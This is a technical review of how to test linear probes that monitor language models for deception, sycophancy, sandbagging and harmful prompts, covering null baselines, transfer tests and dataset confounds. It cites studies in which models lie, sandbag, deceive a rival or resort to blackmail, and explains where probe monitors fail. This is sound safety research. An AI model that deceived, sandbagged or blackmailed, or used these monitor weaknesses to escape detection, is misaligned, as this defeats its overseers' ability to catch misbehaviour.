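The usual null is to shuffle the family labels and retrain the classifier, which should reduce accuracy to 1/k for k families of equal size. If the families are unequal, a classifier can beat 1/k by always naming the largest one. Beating the null shows that the activations contain information that predicts the labels, but that information could be about any difference between the families. In the persona experiment, each family has its own fixed prompt, so 100% accuracy might only mean that the activations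 contain traces of the prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore also used situations designed to induce each kind of agreement without a persona, and a probe still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. They acknowledge that regularities in the text of the situations may explain part of this accuracy.

Zolfaghari shows how weak the shuffled-label null can be. Shuffling the labels reduced the probes' AUROC to between 0.495 and 0.500, which is chance level. But Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two further copies of each model on arbitrary subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished those copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, so almost perfect separation was possible without any difference in honesty. For behaviour families, a comparable control is to train a classifier to distinguish two datasets from the same family. If classifiers distinguish those datasets as well as they distinguish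 the families, their success with the families is not evidence that the model represents the families differently.

Zolfaghari argues that this fine-tuning fingerprint is largely distinct from the honesty direction because their average absolute cosine similarity is below 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.038, which is small but roughly three times the average of about 0.012 expected for random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions. Removing the fingerprint also raised the honesty probe's log-loss, an error measure that penalises misplaced confidence, by 10.6%.

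### Angles between subspaces

A single direction may not be enough to represent a behaviour, which can instead correspond to a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of several directions. Principal angles are a way to compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen in the same subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of V are the same for the other, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

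Principal angles can show that two subspaces share some directions and differ in others, which a single cosine can't do. For example, in three dimensions, the plane containing the first and second axes and the plane containing the first and third share the first axis and are otherwise at right angles, so the cosines of their principal angles are 1 and 0.

Jain and colleagues represented each sycophantic persona by a 50-dimensional subspace at layer 18 and measured the principal angles between each pair of subspaces. For warmth and conflict avoidance, 17 of the 50 angles had a cosine above 0.9, and the average cosine was 0.77. The corresponding figures were 13 and 0.75 for warmth and approval, and 8 and 0.68 for approval and conflict avoidance. Jain and colleagues conclude that the personas share a dominant sycophancy direction and differ in directions with less variance.

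Whether those numbers are high depends heavily on the null. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of the model's full 3,584-dimensional space would have no cosine much above 0.23. But if the activations varied evenly over just 100 dimensions, two random subspaces would have an average cosine of 0.64 and about 14 cosines above 0.9, similar to the measured values. The estimate of 100 effective dimensions comes from a different model and different data, so this doesn't show that the overlap is accidental. Because the choice of null matters this much, it should use either random subspaces drawn to match the spread of the activations or subspaces computed from shuffled labels.

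Vennemeyer and colleagues compare behaviours using only one direction for each. They compute a difference-of-means direction for the behaviour on each of nine datasets, scale the nine directions to equal length, and extract the leading direction by singular value decomposition. This reduces the influence of any one dataset, but two behaviours that share a leading direction and differ in the second would look identical.

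### Clustering

If there are many directions, such as one per dataset, an algorithm can group them without seeing the family labels. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the groups match the families. It counts the pairs of directions that both groupings put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance, so that random groupings average 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

With few directions, a grouping can match the behaviour families perfectly by chance. Six directions can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random split of this kind recovers the two families 10% of the time. For nine directions in three families of three, the chance is 1 in 280. The null distribution should come from shuffling family labels between whole directions, because shuffling them between individual examples would treat a handful of datasets as thousands of independent observations.

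The choice of clustering algorithm also affects the score. Jain and colleagues clustered individual activations from the three sycophantic personas and the neutral one, after removing shared content. At layer 18, k-means, which takes the number of groups as an input, scored 1.000, while spectral clustering, which cuts a graph of near neighbours, scored 0.751. At layer 22, both scored 1.000, but HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions, scored 0.714 because it merged warmth with conflict avoidance.

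Groups can be close together even when the index is perfect. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. At layer 18 it was only 0.365. Clustering also has the same weakness as classification, since directions may group by the source of their data rather than by behaviour.

### Mahalanobis cosine

The plain cosine counts every entry of a direction equally, even an entry that barely varies in the data and so hardly affects the probe's scores. Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the inner product by S, the covariance matrix of the test data:

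cos_S(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ S w_B / √((w_Aᵀ S w_A)(w_Bᵀ S w_B))

The probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have a plain cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.80, so they seem nearly opposite. If the first entry of the test activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, then S = diag(100, 1) and the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. It is high because the probes' weights differ only on the second entry, which varies much less than the first. For example, an activation of (10, 1) scores 13 on the first probe and 7 on the second, and (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13.

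The Mahalanobis cosine also needs its own null distribution. In this example, almost any two random directions would have a value close to 1 or −1, because the first entry dominates nearly every score. In general, the Mahalanobis cosines of random directions have a standard deviation of about 1/√D, where D is the participation ratio of S (the formula used for the effective number of dimensions in EMERGE). For D = 100, the standard deviation is 0.1, compared with 0.011 for plain cosines in 8,192 dimensions.

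Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each of their truth and lying datasets and tested it on the others. A linear fit using the Mahalanobis cosine between two datasets' probes predicted one probe's AUROC on the other dataset with an R² of 0.98. With the plain cosine, R² was 0.56. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including a pair where the probe transferred with an AUROC of 0.99.

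*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the comparison on three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including gender classification and standard language benchmarks, and the result held. R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was at least 0.93 in every condition, while R² for the plain cosine fell as low as 0.06.

The AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine both depend on how far apart the source probe places the target's two classes. Let s be the distance between the class averages along the source probe, measured in within-class standard deviations. If the classes are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the target's own probe separates its classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). At s = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and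 the cosine is 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one measure against the other gives nearly a straight line.

This explanation also makes an R² of 0.98 less impressive. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. When the target's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores are close to the true labels, so correlating another probe's scores with them is almost the same as testing that probe on the target. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore partly a measure of transfer itself. Computing it also requires labelled target data to train the second probe, and anyone with that data can measure the AUROC directly. It is mainly useful for showing that a plain cosine near zero can come from entries that have little effect on the scores.

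A straight line fits less well in some conditions. R² fell to 0.79 when Ying and colleagues used difference-of-means probes, and to 0.83 when they used the within-class covariance instead of the full covariance. In simulations, R² was 0.84 with very unequal classes and 0.67 with poorly separated ones.

### The choice of probe and layer

Two types of probe can make the same two behaviours look nearly the same or nearly opposite, because the cosine between their directions can change sign even when the data are the same. Suppose two behaviours have difference-of-means directions of (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Suppose also that the examples within each class have a variance of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second. Fisher's linear discriminant, which logistic regression approximates, divides each entry of the direction by that entry's variance. This gives (1/3, 1) and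 (1/3, −1), which have a cosine of −0.8.

A probe's settings can also affect the result. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, and a strong penalty pulls the direction it finds towards the difference of means. Ying and colleagues found that training models to be chat assistants moved their representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, but in two Qwen models this appeared only when they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1. Before comparing behaviours, a researcher can compare several probes fitted to the same behaviour, as Bajwa and Poesio did with five, to see how much the result depends on the method.

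The choice of layer can matter just as much. In Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to about 0.07 at layer 25, and rose somewhat from layer 30 onwards. Averaging over layers, as *ORBIT* does, would hide such a change. The best layer also varies with the behaviour. In the 32-layer model that Bajwa and Poesio studied, detection was best at layer 12 for deception and layer 19 for sycophancy, so no single layer was best for both.

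The way a study chooses which layer to analyse can bias its conclusion. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type that transferred best between kinds of truth, which favours finding something shared. Jain and colleagues based their geometric analysis on layer 18, where the personas were furthest apart, which favours finding differences. Reporting results for every layer would show how much the conclusion depends on this choice. A study that reports only the best layer should build its null distribution by choosing the best layer again each time it shuffles the labels.

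## Testing a probe on a kind of behaviour it was not trained on

Directions and angles describe how a model represents the behaviours researchers have already collected. A developer also wants to know whether a probe trained on those behaviours would catch a new one. Researchers test this by leaving some data out of training and scoring the probe on it. The same method can look almost perfect or do worse than guessing, depending on which data they leave out.

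### From held-out examples to held-out families

The easiest test uses random examples held out from the training datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. About half were attacks on a language model, such as jailbreaks or instructions hidden in an email. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B separated attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.996. This result supports only the claim that activations differ between the two classes in these datasets.

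As Bajwa and Poesio point out, such a score can't show whether a probe has learned the behaviour or something correlated with it. In Fomin's collection, the source dataset is an obvious correlate, because most of the datasets consist entirely of attacks or entirely of harmless prompts. A probe that recognises a prompt's source can therefore usually classify it correctly. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations 89% of the time. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the labels in many public safety datasets can be predicted from the words alone.

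In a harder test, Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets but one, scored it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912. Performance also fell on datasets that mix both classes, and in one evenly split dataset accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied Fomin's procedure to 29 datasets, where the best probe reached 0.918, compared with 0.998 on held-out examples.

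A good score on a held-out dataset supports the claim that the probe detects one kind of behaviour across sources, provided the sources really differ. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0, and every other pairing of the three topics gave the same result. But all the lies came from one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it. A stricter test would change the format of the lie as well as its topic.

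The leave-one-family-out test removes every dataset of one behaviour family from training. It comes closest to the situation a developer faces when a kind of misbehaviour appears that nobody has listed. Fomin tried a version of it with categories of attack. The overall AUROC fell by another 0.028, but the effect varied widely by category. The probe caught 71.1% of harmful requests when one of the two datasets of them was missing from training, and only 44.6% when both were. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, the difference was about one percentage point.

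A good score on this test supports the claim that training on the other families was enough to detect the held-out family. It is only weak evidence that a probe would detect a family outside the study, because a study with five families has only five such results, however many thousands of examples it uses.

To build a full grid, researchers train a separate probe on each family and test it on every other family, so five families give 20 results. The grid shows which pairs of families share something a probe can use, and whether transfer works equally well in both directions. It can also explain a good leave-one-family-out score, which may come from a single training family that resembles the held-out one. The grid can't show what a probe would learn from several families together.

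### Why poor transfer does not rule out a shared direction

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer does not show that two behaviours have nothing in common inside the model, because a probe can fail to find a direction that exists. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) makes this kind of inference about truthfulness. Its probes generalised across datasets little better than a method that used only the model's output probabilities, and the paper concludes from this that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms.

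A probe trained on one kind of misaligned behaviour can fail on another even when the two kinds share a component. For example, suppose two-dimensional activations average (0, 0) for good behaviour, (1, 3) for kind A and (1, −3) for kind B, and each entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The shared component is the first entry, which averages 1 for both kinds and 0 for good behaviour. A difference-of-means probe trained on A has the direction (1, 3). Along that direction, A averages √10 ≈ 3.16 standard deviations above good behaviour, so the AUROC on A is Φ(3.16/√2) ≈ 0.99. The average score of B is 1·1 + 3·(−3) = −8, which is 2.53 standard deviations below good behaviour, so the AUROC on B is 0.04. A probe with the direction (1, 0) would have an AUROC of 0.76 on both kinds.

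The probe for A gives most of its weight to the second entry because that entry is a much better guide to A, and nothing in the data for A counts against relying on it. The resulting score of 0.04 is far from what guessing would give, because the probe ranks B and good behaviour in almost exactly the wrong order. A score far below chance is evidence that the two kinds of behaviour are related, but not in a way that helps a monitor.

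Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this arrangement in real models. Probes trained on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". Bürger and colleagues approximated each activation as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G is general, while the effect of t_P reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds roughly t_G + t_P, but true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. By including both types of statement in training, Bürger and colleagues could estimate t_G separately, and it classified both types accurately on topics they had left out. Used alone, t_P did well on affirmative statements and got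 nearly every negated one wrong.

Training a probe on more varied data can help it transfer. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on a single dataset performed close to chance on others, but one trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly, as Ying and colleagues note.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and found that its AUROC on sandbagging was only 0.606. To look for a direction shared by the two behaviours, they split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most, and let the probe use only a few of them. With about 14 well-chosen components, the AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832, though the probe's weights were still fitted only to role-play. A probe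 trained on sandbagging itself reached 0.869.

However, Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples of sandbagging to choose those components, so 0.832 is an upper limit. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any sandbagging data, the AUROC was 0.662. So even if a direction works on both kinds, a developer who has no examples of the new kind may be unable to find it.

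The existence of such a direction also doesn't establish a common component, because one direction can detect two kinds of behaviour that share nothing, as (1, 1) did for kinds at (3, 0) and (0, 3). This applies both to a search that uses labels for both kinds and to the joint probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their kinds of truth and lying.

A probe's success on a kind of behaviour it was not trained on is much stronger evidence of a shared component than its success on the kinds it was trained on. Suppose the activations have a third entry, with A at (1, 3, 0), B at (1, −3, 0) and a new kind C at (1, 0, 3). A difference-of-means probe trained on A and B together has the direction (1, 0, 0), because their second entries cancel, and its AUROC on C is 0.76. A probe trained on A alone reaches only 0.59 on C. If C were at (0, 0, 3), with no shared component, the joint probe would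 score 0.5.

Failure is ambiguous even in this test. If the researcher trains on A and C and leaves out B, the kind-specific entries no longer cancel, and the AUROC on B is 0.15, even though all three kinds have the same shared component as before.

### Why good transfer does not rule out specific directions

Good transfer can also mislead, because a probe can transfer well even when the model represents the two kinds differently. With A at (3, 1) and B at (3, −1), as in an earlier example, a probe trained on A detects B with an AUROC of 0.96. But if a researcher deletes the first entry and trains a new probe on A, it has an AUROC of 0.76 on A and 0.24 on B. The second entry separates A from B, but the original probe relied mostly on the stronger signal in the first entry, which A and B share.

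Ying and colleagues found such leftover signals for truth. After they removed the directions that several domains shared, new probes still worked well within a single domain but performed near chance in the others. A transfer test alone would not reveal these domain-specific directions, whatever the scores. To find them, a researcher has to remove the shared directions first or train a probe to tell the kinds apart.

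### An audit with all four tests

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran all four tests with the same kind of probe and included controls that many probe studies omit. Their datasets form two families, compliance and safety. The four compliance datasets are OmniCompliance, which pairs rules with scenarios from 20 areas of regulation and company policy, and the finance, law and medicine parts of the TRIDENT benchmark. The seven safety datasets contain harmful and harmless text. The probe is a difference of means on last-token activations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at the layer where it performs best on labelled validation data.

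The model only reads these texts and doesn't break the rules or deceive anyone itself, so the audit is more useful as an example of how to run such tests than as evidence about scheming.

Sadhu and colleagues' probe had a mean AUROC of 0.849 on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. When they trained it on ten datasets and tested it on the eleventh, the mean was 0.728. Random directions that went through the same search for the best layer averaged 0.557, so the search alone does not explain the probe's score. But a word-count classifier trained and tested on the same datasets also averaged 0.728.

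The random directions score above 0.5 because of the layer search. At each layer, a random direction scores slightly above or below 0.5, and the search keeps the layer with the highest score. When Sadhu and colleagues trained and tested on OmniCompliance alone, random directions reached 0.714, so the probe's AUROC of 0.952 there is less impressive than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

The probe and the word-count classifier tied on average, but their scores differed widely on individual held-out datasets. With OmniCompliance held out, the probe scored 0.783 and the word-count classifier 0.523. With TRIDENT's law part held out, the probe scored 0.549, no better than random directions, and the word-count classifier scored 0.865. Excluding OmniCompliance from the averages puts the word-count classifier ahead, at 0.749 to 0.723. The probe's mean was slightly higher on larger models, at about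 0.76 for both 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The TRIDENT results also show that a held-out dataset can be too easy a test. The probe did as well on the medical part without training on it (0.917) as it did after training on it (0.916), presumably because the training data still included finance and law, which come from the same benchmark.

Removing a whole family from training hurt performance far more. A probe trained only on compliance data averaged 0.552 on the safety datasets and did not exceed 0.60 on any of the seven. A probe trained only on safety data averaged 0.476 on the compliance datasets, but its scores varied widely, with 0.784 on OmniCompliance, 0.294 on finance and 0.314 on law.

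Sadhu and colleagues conclude that transfer holds within a family and collapses across families. Their full grid suggests a somewhat different grouping. These are the average AUROCs when OmniCompliance, the TRIDENT datasets and the safety datasets are three separate groups, excluding tests of a dataset on itself:

| Training dataset | Tested on OmniCompliance | Tested on TRIDENT | Tested on safety data |
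|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | – | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| One TRIDENT dataset | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| One safety dataset | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

OmniCompliance has more in common with the safety datasets than with TRIDENT, although both are grouped as compliance datasets. This fits the earlier finding that adding TRIDENT to the training data barely changed the AUROC on OmniCompliance (0.784 without it, 0.783 with it). The collapse in performance from safety to compliance occurs on TRIDENT. Researchers usually define families by subject matter before they look at any activations, so a leave-one-family-out score depends on whether those families match how the model represents the data.

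The scores around 0.3 mean that something that distinguishes harmful text in the safety data also tends to distinguish the compliant cases in TRIDENT. It may have nothing to do with compliance. Word counts alone separate TRIDENT's two classes with an AUROC of 0.910, so a difference in style could be enough to reverse the probe's ranking.

### What the compliance probe detects

When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every OmniCompliance case and refitted the probe, its AUROC was 0.955, slightly above the 0.952 it had with the rule. Substituting a rule from an unrelated area also made no difference, but deleting the scenario and keeping the rule lowered the AUROC to 0.563. The probe apparently responds to whether a scenario sounds like misconduct, although a compliance detector should need the rule.

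The rule may be redundant in OmniCompliance, in which case a good detector could ignore it. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built 200 sets of four cases, each combining two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the verdict. In one set, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second swaps the limits. The account holds $2,500 and is retail in one scenario and institutional in the other.

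On these cases, the original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 in three models, and the best probe trained on the new cases reached 0.67. Specialised guard models also scored near chance, including one that receives the rule as an input and usually cites the right clause. A general language model that had to answer in a single token never got all four verdicts in a set right. When it could reason step by step, it got all four right in 74% of a sample of 40 sets, so the cases are solvable.

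Many public benchmarks can't expose this weakness because their labels can be predicted from the wording alone. Sadhu and colleagues measured the lexical floor of seven compliance benchmarks, which is the AUROC that a word-count classifier reaches without processing a rule and a case together. In four of them, the floor was about 0.90 or higher and the probe did not clearly beat it: DynaBench (0.982), AIReg-Bench (0.957), SafePyramid (above 0.90) and OmniCompliance (0.896). On SafePyramid, the classifier needed only the text of the rule, not the conversation it applied to. AIReg-Bench had this problem even though human experts labelled it.

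A lexical floor, like a probe's score, depends on the training and test data. The DynaBench figure comes from a word-count classifier trained and tested within the benchmark's test set. When Sadhu and colleagues instead trained the classifier on DynaBench's separate training set, it scored near chance on the test set. A fair comparison must use the same training data and the same test data for the classifier and the probe.

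OmniCompliance is the most arguable of the four, because the probe's average of 0.952 is well above 0.896. But Sadhu and colleagues had set a stricter standard before running the experiment. The probe had to beat the best of several simple baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 areas, and it did so in 11. In 14 areas, the best baseline was a direction for positive and negative sentiment they had fitted to film reviews.

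The probe did worst on IFEval, where it scored 0.628. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response followed instructions, and it offered few shortcuts, with predictions based on word counts scoring only 0.574.

### Directions can carry over when thresholds do not

Sadhu and colleagues also tested directions and thresholds separately, applying those fitted to each of OmniCompliance's 20 areas to the other 19. The directions carried over well, with an average AUROC of 0.943 and none below 0.79 in 380 pairings, but the thresholds did not. Thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless cases in their own area flagged a median of 7% in other areas, and more than a quarter in the worst twentieth of pairings.

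AUROC computed within one area can't show whether a threshold chosen in another area still works, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the cases. Suppose every score in a new area is 2 points higher than in the old one. The ranking is unchanged, but a harmless case that would have scored 1 now scores 3, so a threshold of 2 wrongly flags it.

Pooling the scores from several held-out datasets before computing the AUROC exposes some of the problem. In *Latent Undertow*, a small neural network's AUROC averaged 0.844 when computed separately for each held-out dataset, but was only 0.747 when computed on the pooled scores. Fomin's 0.912 is a pooled figure, while the compliance audit's 0.728 is an average over datasets, so the difference between them doesn't come only from the data.

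The 20 areas all belong to one dataset with one format, so thresholds may well shift further when the behaviour itself is new. A developer with no examples of that behaviour cannot reset them. A leave-one-family-out study meant to inform monitoring should therefore report misses and false alarms at a threshold fixed in advance, as well as the AUROC.

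## Whether a probe reads the behaviour or the benchmark

Fixing a threshold in advance does not help if the probe is detecting the wrong thing. When a study takes each behaviour family from its own dataset, a classifier that separates the families may only be picking up differences between the datasets, and no score computed on that data can rule this out.

### One dataset per family

Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for deception and −1 for sycophancy, and the second is 5 for coding and −5 for casual chat. If all the deceptive examples come from coding and all the sycophantic ones from chat, the averages are (1, 5) and (−1, −5), and the difference-of-means direction is (2, 10). This probe separates the two datasets perfectly. But it labels sycophancy in coding, at (−1, 5), as deception, with a score of 48, and deception in chat, at (1, −5), as sycophancy, with a score of −48.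 If both behaviours appear equally often in both settings, the effect of the setting cancels out and the direction is (2, 0), which labels all four combinations correctly.

Collecting more examples does not expose the mistake, because every new example has the same pairing of family and setting. Comparing bad replies with good replies from the same dataset helps, because it removes whatever the whole dataset has in common, such as its topic. But the bad replies may still differ from the good ones in ways unrelated to the behaviour. If the sycophantic replies in one dataset are longer than the candid ones, and the deceptive replies in another all follow an instruction to lie, the two directions will differ even if the model represents both behaviours in the same way.

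In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing". The paper's experiments use a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for reporting the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are identical in every ally conversation, so the probe could equally well be detecting the called-for answer, and its low score doesn't establish that the model had hidden the truth. Scored against the called-for answer, the probe has an AUROC of 0.994 with the rival, because the two labels are opposites there and the two scores must add up to 1.

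A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the information had not been lost. This probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a copy of the bit retained from the prompt, so the result does not show that the model "believed" anything.

### The setting

Probes can identify a setting far more easily than a behaviour. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tried to predict misbehaviour before it happened. They started Llama-3.1-8B's replies with unsafe text and took activations at the last token of that text. Their probes identified the domain of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one domain and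 testing on another gave no gain in five of six ordered pairs of domains. If misbehaviour is more common in some domains than in others, a probe can score reasonably well by identifying the domain.

Fomin and colleagues also used a minimal pair, meaning two texts that are identical except for the difference under study. In their experiments with Gemma-3-27B, the two texts shared an opening, and the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the texts first differed. The architecture implies this result, since a transformer of this kind computes each activation only from the text so far. A probe that seems to predict different actions from the shared opening must be using something else, such as how often that sort of scenario ends badly.

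A crossed design is a more general control, because it combines every value of one factor with every value of another. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies one to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train probes for this ability on benchmark questions and real user chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational text that stood in for informal evaluation. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B labelled each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

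| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation | User chats | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user chats | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The probe with the usual training data was clearly detecting format. Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four kinds had learnt to detect the context, but this is doubtful. The conversational evaluation prompts are opening lines from a single dialogue-comprehension dataset, without the questions that would make them a test, so a probe that labels all of them correctly has probably learnt to recognise that dataset. Activations have thousands of entries, which lets a linear probe separate almost any grouping of four distinct sources. A crossed design therefore also needs test data from a source or setting that the training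 data did not include.

Devbunova handled length separately. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user chats 113, so Devbunova sampled chats until the two length distributions matched. The same method works for replies, where length matters just as much.

### The instruction to misbehave

Many deception datasets get their lies by asking for them, so a probe may detect the request instead of the lie.

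Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using personas that deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half from the personas and half from the ordinary assistant. In this data, the system prompt perfectly predicts whether a reply is true. They then placed both replies to each question after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer distinguished true replies from false ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.438. A probe that uses the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

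These drops do not prove that the probes had been detecting the prompt, because after a flat-earther prompt, a true statement about the Earth is also unlikely and goes against the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built three more datasets: in the first, true answers are less likely than false ones; in the second, they contradict what the persona believes; and in the third, they break an instruction. For the third, they told the model to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this dataset, between 0.03 and 0.39. The other scored 0.956, but it ranked false answers above true ones on other tests.

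One of the earlier probes had been trained on honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts. This removed the prompt as a confound, and the probe's score hardly changed under the shared persona prompt (0.906 to 0.901). But it scored 0.032 on the compliance test, so another confound remained.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. The perfect scores are unsurprising because they chose the training data to break those correlations. The persona result is better evidence because the training data contained no such personas. There are probably more confounds to find, since in Gemma-4-31B the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

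A simpler control is to replace the reply with text that makes no claim. When Jayabahu did this, probes still separated honest instructions from deceptive ones, although there was no lie to detect. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage, cancels some of these effects by subtraction. It adds "Yes." and "No." in turn as the model's answer to a follow-up question and uses the difference between the two probe scores, which removes anything the preceding text adds equally to both.

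### Replies the model did not write

Researchers often write the good and bad replies themselves, or have another model write them, and then run the studied model over the text. This makes the examples easy to match, but a probe may learn to detect text that the studied model would not have produced. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that probes trained on such text can fail when applied to text the studied model generated itself (on-policy data).

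It is hard to both match prompts and use on-policy data. The persona replies in von Klinski and colleagues' first test are on-policy, but the label can be predicted from the prompt. The shared-prompt version fixes this, but the model would hardly ever give the true replies in that role. One way round the problem is to sample many replies to the same prompt, with no instruction to misbehave, and use the prompts that yield both good and bad replies. This takes more sampling, and may take a great deal more for rare behaviours.

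### Wording and saturated scores

The compliance audit showed that the lexical floor is an easy check to run on any benchmark. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, computed it for the task of telling malicious requests from harmless ones. Their probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the training datasets, but classifiers that counted words and short phrases reached between 84% and 100%. Some probes failed completely on new datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27B, with 99.4% accuracy on its own data, missed every malicious request in the HarmBench benchmark.

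A high floor shows that wording is enough to do the task, but the probe may still rely on something else. Wang and colleagues tested whether probes rely on wording by having a language model replace the harmful part of each request and keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. When the language model rephrased the harmless requests from two of the benchmarks, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Individual words also mattered, as probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as one about killing a Python process.

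Probes sometimes beat text-only classifiers by a wide margin. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to identify what capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes had a joint accuracy of 60.5% across the label categories, against 38.6% for a word-count classifier and 37.3% for one based on sentence embeddings. On ordinary requests, the probes reached 94.0%. They had evidently learnt something beyond wording, but they also relied on it. For misbehaviour, a comparable test would include sycophantic replies that sound critical and honest reports that sound evasive.

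Another useful baseline is the score on an untrained model, because even a network with random weights gives every token its own vector, which can let a probe separate prompts by their vocabulary. This comparison is possible for Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published copies of the model from throughout its training. Even near initialisation, difference-of-means directions separate seven categories of harmful prompt, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations, from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 or more. The score stays close to its ceiling for the rest of training, so it cannot show when, or whether, the model comes to represent harm. When the test prompts are reworded to avoid the vocabulary of the probe's training prompts, the early scores drop to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 and then rise gradually during the model's training.

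The arrangement of the categories also appears early. At the first checkpoint, the directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs already form a fairly tight group, with privacy further away. The largest rearrangement comes later, so training does contribute, but a plot that shows several distinct kinds of harm may partly reflect differences in their vocabulary. Anyone who uses cosines as evidence of separate representations should also compute them on an untrained copy of the model.

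The Olmo results also show why one shuffled-label control run is not enough. Over 20 runs with random labels, the average AUROC was 0.512, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But at later checkpoints, individual runs varied so much that a single one could easily have looked like a successful detector or an inverted one.

### Directions for something else

A probe or steering vector may work for reasons that have little to do with the concept it is named after. Fomin and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B with directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. They then compared those directions with learned directions for cats, weather, sports and geography, which weakened the case for an emotion-specific effect. These topic directions are a stronger control than random ones because, like the emotion directions, they lie where the model's activations vary.

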